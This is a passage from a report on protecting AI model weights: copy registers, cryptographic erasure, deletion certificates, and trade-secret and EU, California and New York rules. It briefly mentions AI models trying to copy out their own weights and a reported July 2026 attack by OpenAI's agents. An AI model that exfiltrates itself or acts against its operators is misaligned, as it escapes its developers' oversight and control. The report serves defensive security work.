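When a copy's life ends, the developer should be able to assemble its records without searching through a dozen systems. The checkpoint hash links the records to the model, and the grant number links them to the decision that allowed the access. In this example, every record for C-0009 carries the hash 7c1e…b94d and the number WA-2431:

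| Stage | Record | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 12 November, 10:50: M. Lindqvist and S. Rao approve one half-byte copy for seven days | Approval system |
| Creation | 12 November, 13:40: job 5512 finishes making C-0009 from C-0001 | Conversion program and register |
| Use | 12 to 19 November: server 14 alone receives key K-118; Adeyemi runs 38 tests | Key service and server |
| Revocation | 19 November, 17:00: Adeyemi's access ends; a test request at 17:01 fails | Credential service |
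| Destruction | 19 November, 17:30: disk wiped and key K-118 destroyed; certificate D-0311 | Storage system and key service |
| Integrity | Proofs that each record is in the log, with receipts for the roots | Log and outside auditor |

An auditor can test the file by asking who could have read C-0009 on 14 November. Besides Adeyemi, server 14's administrators and anyone with permission to use key K-118 might also have been able to read it. The file therefore needs to include everyone's permissions as they stood on that day, including permissions that were never used.

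The auditor might then ask whether somebody added the approval after the copying. She can use the proof to calculate the root and compare it with the one the witness received at 11:00 on 12 November. If they match, the approval was in the log more than two hours before the conversion finished. The proof doesn't show that Rao read the request carefully.

An auditor checking whether anyone copied C-0009 should find no descendants listed in the register. The traffic records might also show that only 600 MB left server 14 all week, far too little for a usable copy of a 250 GB model. Someone could still have plugged in a drive and copied the model onto it, so the auditor would also need the data centre's entry records and the results of its searches for unauthorised devices.

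Finally, she could ask whether the register is complete. The developer can't prove that no other copy exists, but she can check a random sample of entries against the copies they describe. If a tenth of 200 entries were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them more than 95 per cent of the time. This can't reveal an unregistered copy, so she should also pick storage locations at random and ask to see the register entry for any weights she finds there.

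## Destroying weights and proving that they are gone

The developer destroyed copy C-0009 half an hour after T. Adeyemi's access ended. It could do this quickly because C-0009 was a single copy on one server, encrypted with a key that the developer controlled. A checkpoint with backups takes much longer to destroy, because storage services keep deleted data for weeks or months in case somebody deleted it by mistake.

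### What deletion leaves behind

On an ordinary disk, deleting a file removes its name from the directory and marks its space as free. The contents stay there until the system reuses the space, and recovery software can often restore them in the meantime.

Cloud storage makes recovery easier still. If an AWS bucket keeps old versions, deleting a checkpoint in the usual way only adds a marker that hides it, and anyone with permission to read old versions can still download it. Google has a similar safeguard called soft delete, which it turned on for all new and existing buckets in March 2024. Customers can restore a deleted file for seven days by default (Google Cloud, *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*), and they can extend this to 90 days or turn the feature off (Google Cloud, *Soft Delete*). Soft delete also protects against insiders who delete files out of spite, so a developer has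 good reason to leave it on for most of its data.

Deleting the original checkpoint does not delete existing snapshots or backups. Cloud snapshots also share data blocks, so deleting the snapshot that first captured the checkpoint does not remove any blocks that a later snapshot still uses. In the eight-copy example, removing the checkpoint from the snapshots requires deleting all five weekly ones. Server caches must be cleared separately.

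The provider may also hold data after the customer can no longer restore it. In 2018 Google Cloud said it usually took about two months to delete data from its active systems and six months from backups. Google gives similar times for its consumer services on its privacy pages and warns that outages, bugs and maintenance can cause delays. These are typical times, so a developer that needs a firm date should get one in its contract.

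### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST publishes the standard American guidance on erasing storage, and revised it in 2025 for the first time in over a decade. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The July draft describes three methods, which differ in how much effort they should withstand.

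| Method | What it does | Who it should stop | Weakness on flash drives | Weakness in rented cloud storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every location the user can reach, or resets the device | Someone with simple recovery tools and the drive's normal connection | Spare cells are out of the user's reach | The customer cannot tell which physical locations held the data |
| Purge | Uses the drive's own erase commands, or destroys its encryption key | A laboratory with the best available techniques | The user has to trust the manufacturer's commands; demagnetising does not work | The customer cannot reach the drive, so destroying the key may be the only option |
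| Destroy | Burns, melts, dissolves or grinds up the drive | The same laboratory | Shredded pieces of dense chips may still hold readable data | The customer does not control the drive, and other customers may be using it |

Overwriting a file on a flash drive may not erase it. The drive spreads writes across its cells to avoid wearing any of them out, so it may write the new data to fresh cells and leave the old data where it was. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can address only 900 GB. Overwriting everything the user can reach could therefore miss up to 124 GB. That is enough space for almost half of C-0009, although the leftover data would probably be scattered fragments of many files.

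Some older procedures called for overwriting a drive as many as 39 times. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against repeated overwriting because the extra passes add so little protection, and they recommend moving to purge or destroy instead. They would also restrict shredding and pulverising to the least sensitive data, because a small fragment holds more data as storage gets denser. Weights are more sensitive than that, so destroying a drive that held them would mean melting, burning or dissolving it.

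A broken drive may not accept commands, so physically destroying it may be the only option. Data centres routinely replace failed drives, and a manufacturer may expect the old one back under warranty. The draft treats a drive returned this way as outside the organisation's control. A developer should pay for the replacement and keep the broken drive, since the price is trivial compared with the cost of training a model.

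NIST published the final version of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* on 26 September 2025, replacing the draft. The announcement highlights new guidance on cryptographic erasure and on how far to trust a vendor's erase commands.

### How cryptographic erasure works

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. With a cloud key service, it usually works like this:

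1. Before the first byte reaches the disk, the system generates a random data key and uses it to encrypt the weights.
2. The key service encrypts the data key with a second key, called a wrapping key, which never leaves the service. The system stores the encrypted data key beside the weights.
3. A server that needs the weights asks the key service to decrypt the data key, then holds it in memory.
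4. When the copy's life ends, the developer stops the programs that use it, clears the data key from their memory and destroys the wrapping key.
5. The encrypted weights are still on the disk and in the backups, but nobody can decrypt them.

A common type of key is 256 bits long and has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need around 10⁵¹ years to search half of them, so a thief would look for another copy of the key instead.

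Destroying an encryption key can take a fraction of a second, however large the encrypted file. But the key is only 32 bytes, so it is much easier to steal than a terabyte of weights. An insider could write it on paper, which an egress limit would not detect. If the insider can also reach an old backup of the encrypted file, they can still decrypt the weights after the official key is destroyed.

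Cryptographic erasure therefore works only under three conditions.

Cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the encryption key, is suitable only if the data was always encrypted under that key. If someone stored the weights before switching on encryption, unencrypted remnants may survive in a flash drive's spare cells. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out cryptographic erasure in that case, and also when nobody knows the drive's history.

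**No other copy of the key exists.** Organisations back up keys because losing one means losing the data. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes periodic backups of all key material. AWS customers can keep keys in their own hardware cluster, but deleting a key does not remove it from the cluster's backups, so AWS tells customers to delete every backup that might contain it. If a customer uses an external key store, deleting the key in AWS does not delete the corresponding external key. If a developer has split a key so that any two of five people can rebuild it, at least four of the five parts must be destroyed.

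If the developer regularly replaces the wrapping key, an old backup may hold a data key encrypted with an earlier version. Google Cloud destroys keys one version at a time, so the developer has to destroy every version that ever protected the weights.

Destroying an encryption key makes the weights unreadable only if no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. A decrypted file in a server's cache stays readable, and AWS warns that deleting a wrapping key, which encrypts other keys, may not immediately affect data keys already in use. A disk attached to a running machine can stay readable until the machine next needs the wrapping key, so the developer has to shut down such machines before destroying the key.

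An inspector cannot confirm that the key was destroyed by reading the disk, because the encrypted data looks the same before and after. The evidence must come from the key service or the drive, and a drive's success message is not always conclusive. Chandramouli and Hibbard's sample statement for drive vendors describes a drive that finds a defect where its key is stored, tries to rewrite that spot, continues, and can still report success. If a drive held unencrypted weights or their key, destroying the hardware as well would be prudent.

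### How long providers keep deleted keys

Cloud providers make customers wait before a key disappears, since a mistake would be irreversible.

| Provider | Waiting period | Default | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | Deletion may come up to 24 hours late |
| Google Cloud | 24 hours to 120 days for most keys, fixed when the customer creates the key | 30 days | Key material may stay in Google's systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled destruction time |
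| Microsoft Azure, with purge protection | 7 to 90 days | 90 days | Nobody can shorten the wait |

Google Cloud's range comes from its *Key version states*, and the extra 45 days from its *Destroy and restore key versions*. Azure's purge protection is optional, but Microsoft says most Azure services that use its key vaults, including storage, require it. Once it is on, even Microsoft cannot override it.

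During the wait, nobody can use the key to decrypt anything, but the weights are not yet destroyed, because an authorised administrator can still restore the key. Cancelling a deletion should need multi-party authorisation, because it restores access to every copy the key protects. AWS customers can set an alarm for attempts to use a key during the wait. An attempt may come from a forgotten server and reveal a copy missing from the developer's register.

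Keys that AWS replicates across regions can take longer to delete. AWS will not delete the main key while a replica exists, and according to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the main key can remain in this state indefinitely. Its waiting period starts only after the last replica is deleted. If the replicas and the main key each have a 30-day waiting period, the process takes at least 60 days.

The developer could delete C-0009's key on 19 November because it held the key in its own key service. On AWS, it could not have deleted the key before 26 November. A developer that wants quick destruction can run its own key hardware, but it then has to prevent accidental deletions itself.

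### The earliest truthful date

A developer can truthfully certify that a checkpoint is gone only when the last copy has gone. For each copy, take the date on which somebody deleted it and add the period for which the system keeps deleted data. The earliest certification date is the latest of the results:

earliest date = latest, over all copies, of (deletion date + retention period)

Suppose the developer deletes a checkpoint everywhere and properly wipes the live copy on 1 December 2026. The storage service keeps old versions for 30 days, snapshots last 35 days, and the off-site backup company keeps deleted data for 180 days.

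| Copy | Retention period | Data gone | Unreadable if the key is destroyed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live copy | 0 days | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Old versions | 30 days | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Snapshots | 35 days | 5 January 2027 | 31 December 2026 |
| Off-site backup | 180 days | 30 May 2027 | 31 December 2026 |
| **Earliest certification date** | | **30 May 2027** | **31 December 2026** |

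Without cryptographic erasure, the off-site backup alone determines when the last copy is gone, so deleting the snapshots sooner would not bring that date forward. Destroying the key brings it forward by 150 days, because each copy becomes unrecoverable when its data expires or its key is destroyed, whichever comes first.

The saving holds only if all the conditions for cryptographic erasure are met. If the backup company received decrypted weights and encrypted them with its own key, the date reverts to 30 May. If a server has an unencrypted cache that nobody wipes until 20 January, the certificate has to wait until then. On Google Cloud, a cautious developer would also allow for the extra 45 days, which moves the date to 14 February 2027.

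Backups made after deletion has begun can extend the wait. If a nightly job copies that forgotten cache to the off-site backup on 19 January, a new 180-day period starts that night and ends on 18 July. The developer should therefore exclude the weights from all backup jobs before deleting anything.

The calculation gives the earliest possible deletion date but does not prove that the deletion happened on time. AWS logs one entry when a customer schedules a key's deletion and another when the key is deleted. The certificate should be based on the second entry. A final certificate issued before the deletion would be untrue, so the developer can meanwhile issue an interim statement such as "Nobody has been able to use the key since 1 December; its destruction is due on 31 December."

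### Copies that must not be deleted

Ransomware attackers often delete a company's backups before encrypting its files, so many companies keep their backups in write-once storage, as they do their logs. On AWS's strictest setting, even the customer's most powerful account can't delete a backup before its lock expires. If a developer backs up the weights this way on 1 December 2026 with a one-year lock, the date on which it can certify their destruction moves to 1 December 2027.

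The best solution is to encrypt the weights with a separate key before they enter the locked backup. The developer can then destroy the key and leave the encrypted data until the lock expires. But if attackers destroy the key, the backup is useless, so the developer needs a well-protected spare, which must later be destroyed too. Many copies, such as those held by an evaluation team or a research partner, don't need a backup if the developer can supply the file again.

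A court can forbid deletion during a lawsuit. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. A court could also order a company to preserve model weights, for example to establish what a former employee took. Destroying the decryption key would then count as destroying evidence, even if the company kept every encrypted file.

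When a preservation duty applies, the developer has to suspend scheduled deletions and expiry rules for the copies the duty covers. The developer can still reduce the risk of theft by moving one encrypted copy to a neutral custodian and, if the court agrees, destroying the rest. The custodian's copy needs its own register entry, and any certificate of destruction should list that copy as an exception.

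More often, an organisation needs to keep proof that a model existed without keeping the model. Hashes, approvals, test results and destruction records take up little space and cannot be used to run a model. A hash will not match rounded or fine-tuned versions, so the developer could also keep a secret random sample of, say, a million weights with their positions. At 2 bytes each, the values take up 2 MB, or 0.0002 per cent of the one-terabyte model. The sample would be useless to a thief but probably enough to recognise a model closely related to the original. Rerunning the model requires the full weights, so before destroying them the developer has to settle whether a regulator may later want to rerun it.

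### Certificates and witnesses

A certificate of destruction is a signed statement of what was destroyed, when, how and by whom. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend one for each device, listing its manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool, and the people who checked the result. Certificate D-0311 for C-0009 might look like this, again with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
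| Copy | C-0009, 250 GB; own hash 2fa8…07d3; made from checkpoint 7c1e…b94d |
| Device | Flash drive in evaluation server 14; manufacturer, model and serial number |
| Method | Purge: the drive's block-erase command, then destruction of key K-118 |
| Tool | Name and version of the erasure program |
| Result | Both commands finished without errors |
| Carried out by | N. Castellano, storage team, 19 November 2026, 17:30, main data centre |
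| Checked by | J. Hale, who compared the drive's report with the key service's log |
| Backups and known copies | No backup job covered this drive; no descendants in the register |

The hashes and the last row matter most for weights. NIST's form covers the device and makes information about backups optional, so a company could fill it in correctly without recording which model was on the drive or where the backups are.

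Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, checking that the erasure finished properly, from validation, deciding whether it was good enough for the data. If a program overwrites a flash drive without errors, the erasure passes verification, but it should fail validation because the drive's spare cells may still hold the weights. Someone other than the person who ran the program should do the validation.

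Cloud customers have trouble with NIST's certificate of sanitization because they don't know which drives held their data. In *Certificate of Sanitization in the Cloud* (2024), a forum user whose customer had demanded a NIST certificate said they had "hit a wall". The user noted that cloud providers follow NIST's guidance when they retire drives, but that this did not produce a certificate for one customer's data. A cloud customer can instead certify that an encryption key was destroyed, citing the key's identifier and log entries. Google Cloud keeps listing destroyed key versions unless someone removes them, according to its *Delete Cloud KMS resources*, so an auditor can look up the key's final state.

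In witnessed destruction, a second person watches a technician remove the drive, checks its serial number and sees it go into the furnace. This makes it hard to substitute another drive, if someone has tracked the original since it left the server. The witness still has to rely on other records to know what was on the drive.

### Inspection and technical proofs

A forensic examiner can do more than a witness. Examiners usually start by copying the whole drive, then search the copy for deleted files, traces of external drives and signs of uploads to cloud accounts. They may find that someone ran an erasure program the night before handing over a laptop, which is informative even if the files are gone. The examiner's copy may also contain the weights, so it needs an expiry date and its own certificate.

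An inspection that finds no copy of the weights is limited evidence that none exists, because it may have missed one. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a former researcher kept a copy, and a 60 per cent chance that an inspection would find it. After an inspection that finds nothing, the chance that the researcher has a copy falls to (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95), or about 2 per cent. Both starting figures are guesses, but the chance falls further when the inspection is more likely to find a copy. An inspection that covers the researcher's cloud accounts and home storage as well as a laptop should therefore reassure a developer more than an inspection of the laptop alone.

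Hardware attestation can reduce how much an auditor has to trust people. The chip signs a statement that it ran a particular, approved erasure program, and the auditor can check that statement remotely. Attestation is more valuable if the developer has used it throughout the copy's life. If only approved enclaves ever received the decryption key, and their programs could not write out the weights, then destroying the key should leave no readable copy. This still depends on the hardware being sound and the approved programs having no flaws.

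Computer scientists have also designed proofs of erasure, in which a device shows that it has no room left for the old data. In a scheme that Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik published in 2010 for small embedded devices, the verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, and the device has to prove that it holds all of that data. Because random data cannot be compressed, a device that secretly keeps b bits of the old contents has to discard b bits of the new data. Its chance of guessing them correctly is only 1 in 2ᵇ, so keeping even 100 bits would almost certainly expose it.

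For a server with an 8 TB disk, this would mean sending 8 TB of random data, which takes about an hour and three quarters over a 10-gigabit link. The larger difficulty is that the verifier must know the device's actual storage capacity, including a flash drive's hidden cells. The server must also be cut off from every other machine. Otherwise it could move the weights to another machine before the test, or store some of the random data there during the test.

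Even if one of these methods proves that a drive is empty, it cannot rule out that someone copied the file before the developer wiped the drive. Meta could have collected a valid certificate of destruction from every researcher it had approved for LLaMA without removing any of the copies on BitTorrent.

Chandramouli and Hibbard write that if an organisation loses track of its storage devices before they reach the wiping station, its records show only that particular devices were sanitised, not that all of them were. An honest certificate for model weights should therefore claim only that the organisation destroyed every copy it knows of, and describe how it looked for others.

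### Destruction by a departing partner

Confidentiality agreements commonly require the recipient to "return or destroy" the material when the work ends. Returning a file does not remove it from the recipient's machines, so an agreement about weights should require destruction. It should also cover reduced-precision versions, fine-tuned versions and training checkpoints, because a recipient could reasonably think that a model it had fine-tuned was its own.

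Many agreements also let the recipient keep whatever is in its routine backups. This is sensible for emails and slides, which would be tedious to remove one by one, but it could leave a model's complete weights on a backup system for years after the partnership ends.

The deadline for the final certificate should follow from the certification rule. Suppose a university's project ends on 1 March 2027, and the company that backs up its servers keeps deleted data for 180 days, so the last backup will not expire until 28 August. If the contract demands a final certificate within 30 days, then unless the university can destroy the backup's key, it has to break the contract or sign something untrue. Asking about retention periods before sending the weights avoids the problem. The university could exclude the weights from its backups from the start, or stop backing them up by 2 September 2026, so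 that the last backup expires as the project ends.

A good agreement would require two statements. The first, on the end date, would confirm that the partner had stopped using the model and deleted the live copies, and would list the remaining copies with their expiry dates. The second, after the last of those dates, would certify destruction and include the supporting logs. Both the administrator who did the work and a senior officer should sign, since the officer may know nothing about the backups and the administrator may lack the authority to speak for the university.

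Lying in a sworn statement can lead to prosecution for perjury, so a careful institution has a strong reason to check before signing. The threat of prosecution does less to deter someone who has already decided to steal, and xAI claims that Xuechen Li's signed assurance was false.

The developer should therefore also have the right to inspect the partner's systems, for perhaps a year after the second statement. If a hospital or university refuses to let the developer search systems that hold patients' or students' data, a neutral examiner can scan them for files that match the model's hashes and for unexplained groups of large files, and report only those. The right should extend to the partner's contractors, because the backup company may hold the last copy. The developer depends less on inspection if the partner's copy runs only in enclaves that require the developer's key.

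### Orders to delete models and files

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered several companies to delete models built with data they should not have used. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had used pictures from its photo app's customers to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the resulting models and algorithms within 90 days of the final order. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from children. In 2023 Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, agreed to delete the images from its face-recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

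These cases were about improper training data, not stolen weights, but the companies also had to find and delete every copy. The FTC relied mainly on the companies' own statements. Everalbum had to swear in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The FTC could demand further reports, records and interviews, but the order did not require an outside expert to search the company's storage. A company that kept an off-site backup for 180 days could not have truthfully signed such a statement within 90 days unless it had destroyed the backup or its encryption key.

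Courts have gone further with former employees. In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order against Li. It required him to surrender his personal devices and give access to his online storage so that xAI's material could be found and removed. It also temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Examining the devices is a much better check than a signature, but it covers only the devices and accounts that someone discloses or discovers.

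In an earlier case, the person who may have held the files refused to help. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading more than 14,000 files before he left and later joined Uber. In May 2017, Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to use its full authority to get the files back by the end of the month and to account for everyone who had seen them. The order let lawyers and experts keep the copies they needed for the case.

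Uber said that the files had never reached its systems. Levandowski, who was not a defendant, invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and Uber dismissed him on 30 May for failing to cooperate. The court could make Uber search its own computers and question its staff, but Uber could not return or delete files that only Levandowski could access.

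## What courts and regulators ask an organisation to show

Waymo could tell Judge Alsup what Anthony Levandowski had taken because its computer records showed the downloads. An organisation that loses model weights will need similar records to show a court that it protected the weights and who took them. Regulators can ask about that protection even if nothing has been stolen.

### Reasonable steps in trade secret law

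The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and the information is valuable because it is secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 likewise requires reasonable steps under the circumstances. Neither law lists the steps, so courts decide case by case what is reasonable.

Judge Richard Posner gave the best-known account of sensible precautions in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a case about drawings of printing-press parts. Rockwell kept the drawings in a vault and made employees sign them out. Outside manufacturers had agreed to return their copies after each order, but Rockwell let them keep the copies in case it ordered again. When 100 of its drawings turned up at a competitor, the trial judge ruled that Rockwell had been too careless to have a trade secret. The appeal court reversed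 the ruling. Posner reasoned that perfect security can cost more than it is worth, so a jury should usually decide whether the precautions were sensible.

He also explained why precautions count as evidence. If a company guards its files well, a rival who has them probably got them improperly. A company that spends money on guarding something also presumably has good reason to think it valuable. Approval and access records particularly help with the first point, because a rival found with a checkpoint that only four people could read will struggle to give an innocent explanation.

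The higher regional court in Stuttgart, Germany, took a similar approach in 2020. It did not demand the best possible protection, but considered it a serious weakness to let employees store secret files on private devices.

Information is legally a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a jury considered that requirement in an AI case at the trial of Linwei Ding. The indictment listed Google's precautions, including badge readers, two-factor authentication and a system that logged some data transfers. Ding's lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be secret. The jury convicted him, so it must have thought Google's measures were good enough, even though the uploads had gone on for almost a year.

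xAI's suit against OpenAI failed in June 2026 because of gaps in its claims about OpenAI's conduct, not because of how xAI had guarded its files. An employer's log may show that an engineer copied a document, but it cannot show whether the engineer's next employer opened it. For that, the claimant needs evidence from the other company's systems, and it has to make a plausible case before a court will let it look there.

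A claimant also has to say what the secret is. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), a federal appeal court held that, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, whether the claimant has done so is normally decided after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Weights should be easy to specify, because a checkpoint's hash identifies the files exactly without revealing them.

No publicly known ruling has decided whether a developer protected its weights well enough. The AI cases so far concern documents and code. Courts will probably expect stronger protection for weights, because they are expensive to produce and a developer can easily keep them on servers.

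### A missing log or an unreturned copy

A missing log does not by itself defeat a trade secret claim, because agreements, permissions and approval records can still show that the organisation took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. The missing log is a bigger problem when the claimant has to prove that the defendant took them. In an American civil case, the claimant must show that its account is more likely true than not. If 20 people could read a copy and nothing shows which of them did, each is on average only 5 per cent likely to be the thief.

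The reason a log is missing also matters. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. Suppose a developer's access log expires after 90 days and the developer learns of a theft on day 200. It has lost useful evidence but broken no rule. If it learns of the theft on day 60 and lets the log expire, the court can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The court can impose the harshest measures, such as telling the jury to assume that the log was unfavourable to the developer, only if it finds that the developer meant to deprive the other side of the log.

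Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The EU directive lets member states set a limit of up to six years. Both periods are far longer than the cloud providers' standard log retention.

An unreturned copy can hurt a trade secret claim more than a missing log. Yellowfin Yachts, an American boat builder, lost a case against a former executive over customer data in 2018, although it had restricted access to its database. The company had encouraged him to keep the data on his own phone and laptop, and he had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement. When he left, nobody asked him to return or delete anything. The appeal court held that no reasonable jury could find that Yellowfin had made reasonable efforts to keep the data secret.

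An owner that lets a partner control access may also have to show that the partner and its users have a duty of confidentiality. In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), a software company had let its licensee, a cargo airline, decide who could use the program. An appeal court upheld the dismissal of the software company's claim because it had not alleged that the airline or the users had such a duty. A developer that lets a cloud company or government customer run its model could face the same objection if the contract covers the partner but not the partner's staff and contractors.

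Suppose a university was meant to destroy its copy of the weights in March 2027 and did not. If the developer asked for the certificate of destruction on time and kept asking, the university's failure should do little harm to a claim against someone else. If the developer heard nothing for three years and never asked, a defendant can argue that the developer had stopped treating the weights as secret. The defendant can also suggest that the files came from the university's copy, and the developer would need the university's logs to rebut this. Once the weights are on a public file-sharing network, as LLaMA's were, records cannot make them secret again, although the owner may still have a claim against whoever leaked them.

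### The EU code's security measures

Courts judge whether an organisation took reasonable steps after a loss, but the EU's AI Act requires protection in advance. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, must give those models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary.

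In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask each company to start by writing a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to include outside groups without state backing, described as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Apart from the currency, this is almost exactly how RAND describes the attackers that SL3 should stop.

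The goal must also cover insiders. The chapter's definition includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy out their own weights. It also includes accidental leaks. Anthropic, which has signed the code, says it does not claim that its ASL-3 standard stops "sophisticated insiders". This may be compatible with the code, because the code lets a company phase in measures as its models become more capable, but a regulator could fairly ask which insiders Anthropic's security goal covers.

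An appendix then lists the measures for weights that the company has not released.

| Aim | What the code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the weights | What each entry should contain |
| Stop copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls on every device that stores the weights, with alerts for such copying | Unneeded copies on managed devices |
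| Protect stored and moving copies | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with keys in a dedicated security chip | When encryption is "appropriate" |
| Protect temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents | How to check this on every server |
| Limit access | Explicit authorisation of the people and programs that need it, rechecked at least every six months | Whether a second person must approve |
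| Resist insiders | Background checks, training in recognising insider threats, and isolation of models that might copy themselves out | Monitoring of people who are leaving |

The rule on temporary storage prohibits even unencrypted caches on a server's disk, such as Mountpoint's, but would allow a cache encrypted with a key held only in memory. The six-monthly check is a weak safeguard against people who leave, because someone who resigned the day after a check could keep access for almost six months before the next one was due.

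Companies may depart from a listed measure if they achieve the same aim another way, but they must justify the substitute in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report also describes how far the company's security follows standards or guidance such as RAND's study, and includes any available reports from outside security reviews. Regular outside reviews are necessary only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, which the company presumably assesses first.

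The code's duty to protect a model lasts until its weights are public or "securely deleted". Samwald and colleagues do not define secure deletion or ask for a certificate, but a company that stops protecting a model would need some evidence that the copies were gone. The duty also ends if at least one model with public weights is more capable. As open models improve, the code will therefore stop requiring companies to protect old checkpoints, though trade secret law may still protect them if their owner keeps guarding them.

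If weights are stolen, the company must send a first report within five days of learning of it. It must give the start and end dates of the incident, or its best estimate, and the chain of events. A company that kept logs for only 30 days would often have to guess at these details. The code's introduction warns that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company notices an incident. Companies must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

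### Signatures and the Commission's questions

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that don't sign should explain how their measures compare with the code's and can expect more requests for information. It also accepts that signatories may need time to put the cybersecurity measures in place. Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply with the Act by August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

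The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that two days before the powers began, OpenAI published an account of how its work matches the code.

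The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to Borak, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Many of the requests were about copyright.

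The Commission also sent questions about security to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it mainly wanted to know how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with security advice from outsiders. In October she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.

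By late November the Commission had gone back to both companies. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and how their security had changed since. It does not appear to have published any answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has seen a copy register or only a description of one.

### State laws and the White House accord

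California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not prescribe specific controls, but the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, as La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* notes. This means developers take on less legal risk if they keep their commitments vague.

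California's SB 53 requires developers to report theft of weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a hidden copy of its best model would therefore not have to report it in California if no one was hurt, but would have five days to report the theft under the EU's code. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the same gap left out another kind of incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

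California has started to add outside checks. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes the latter bill's author as saying that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state also recommended legislation with security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Other governments may copy what works, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

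Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. These could be the first audits under state law to test a developer's controls on weights, if they cover those controls.

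At federal level there is only a promise to "self-police", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

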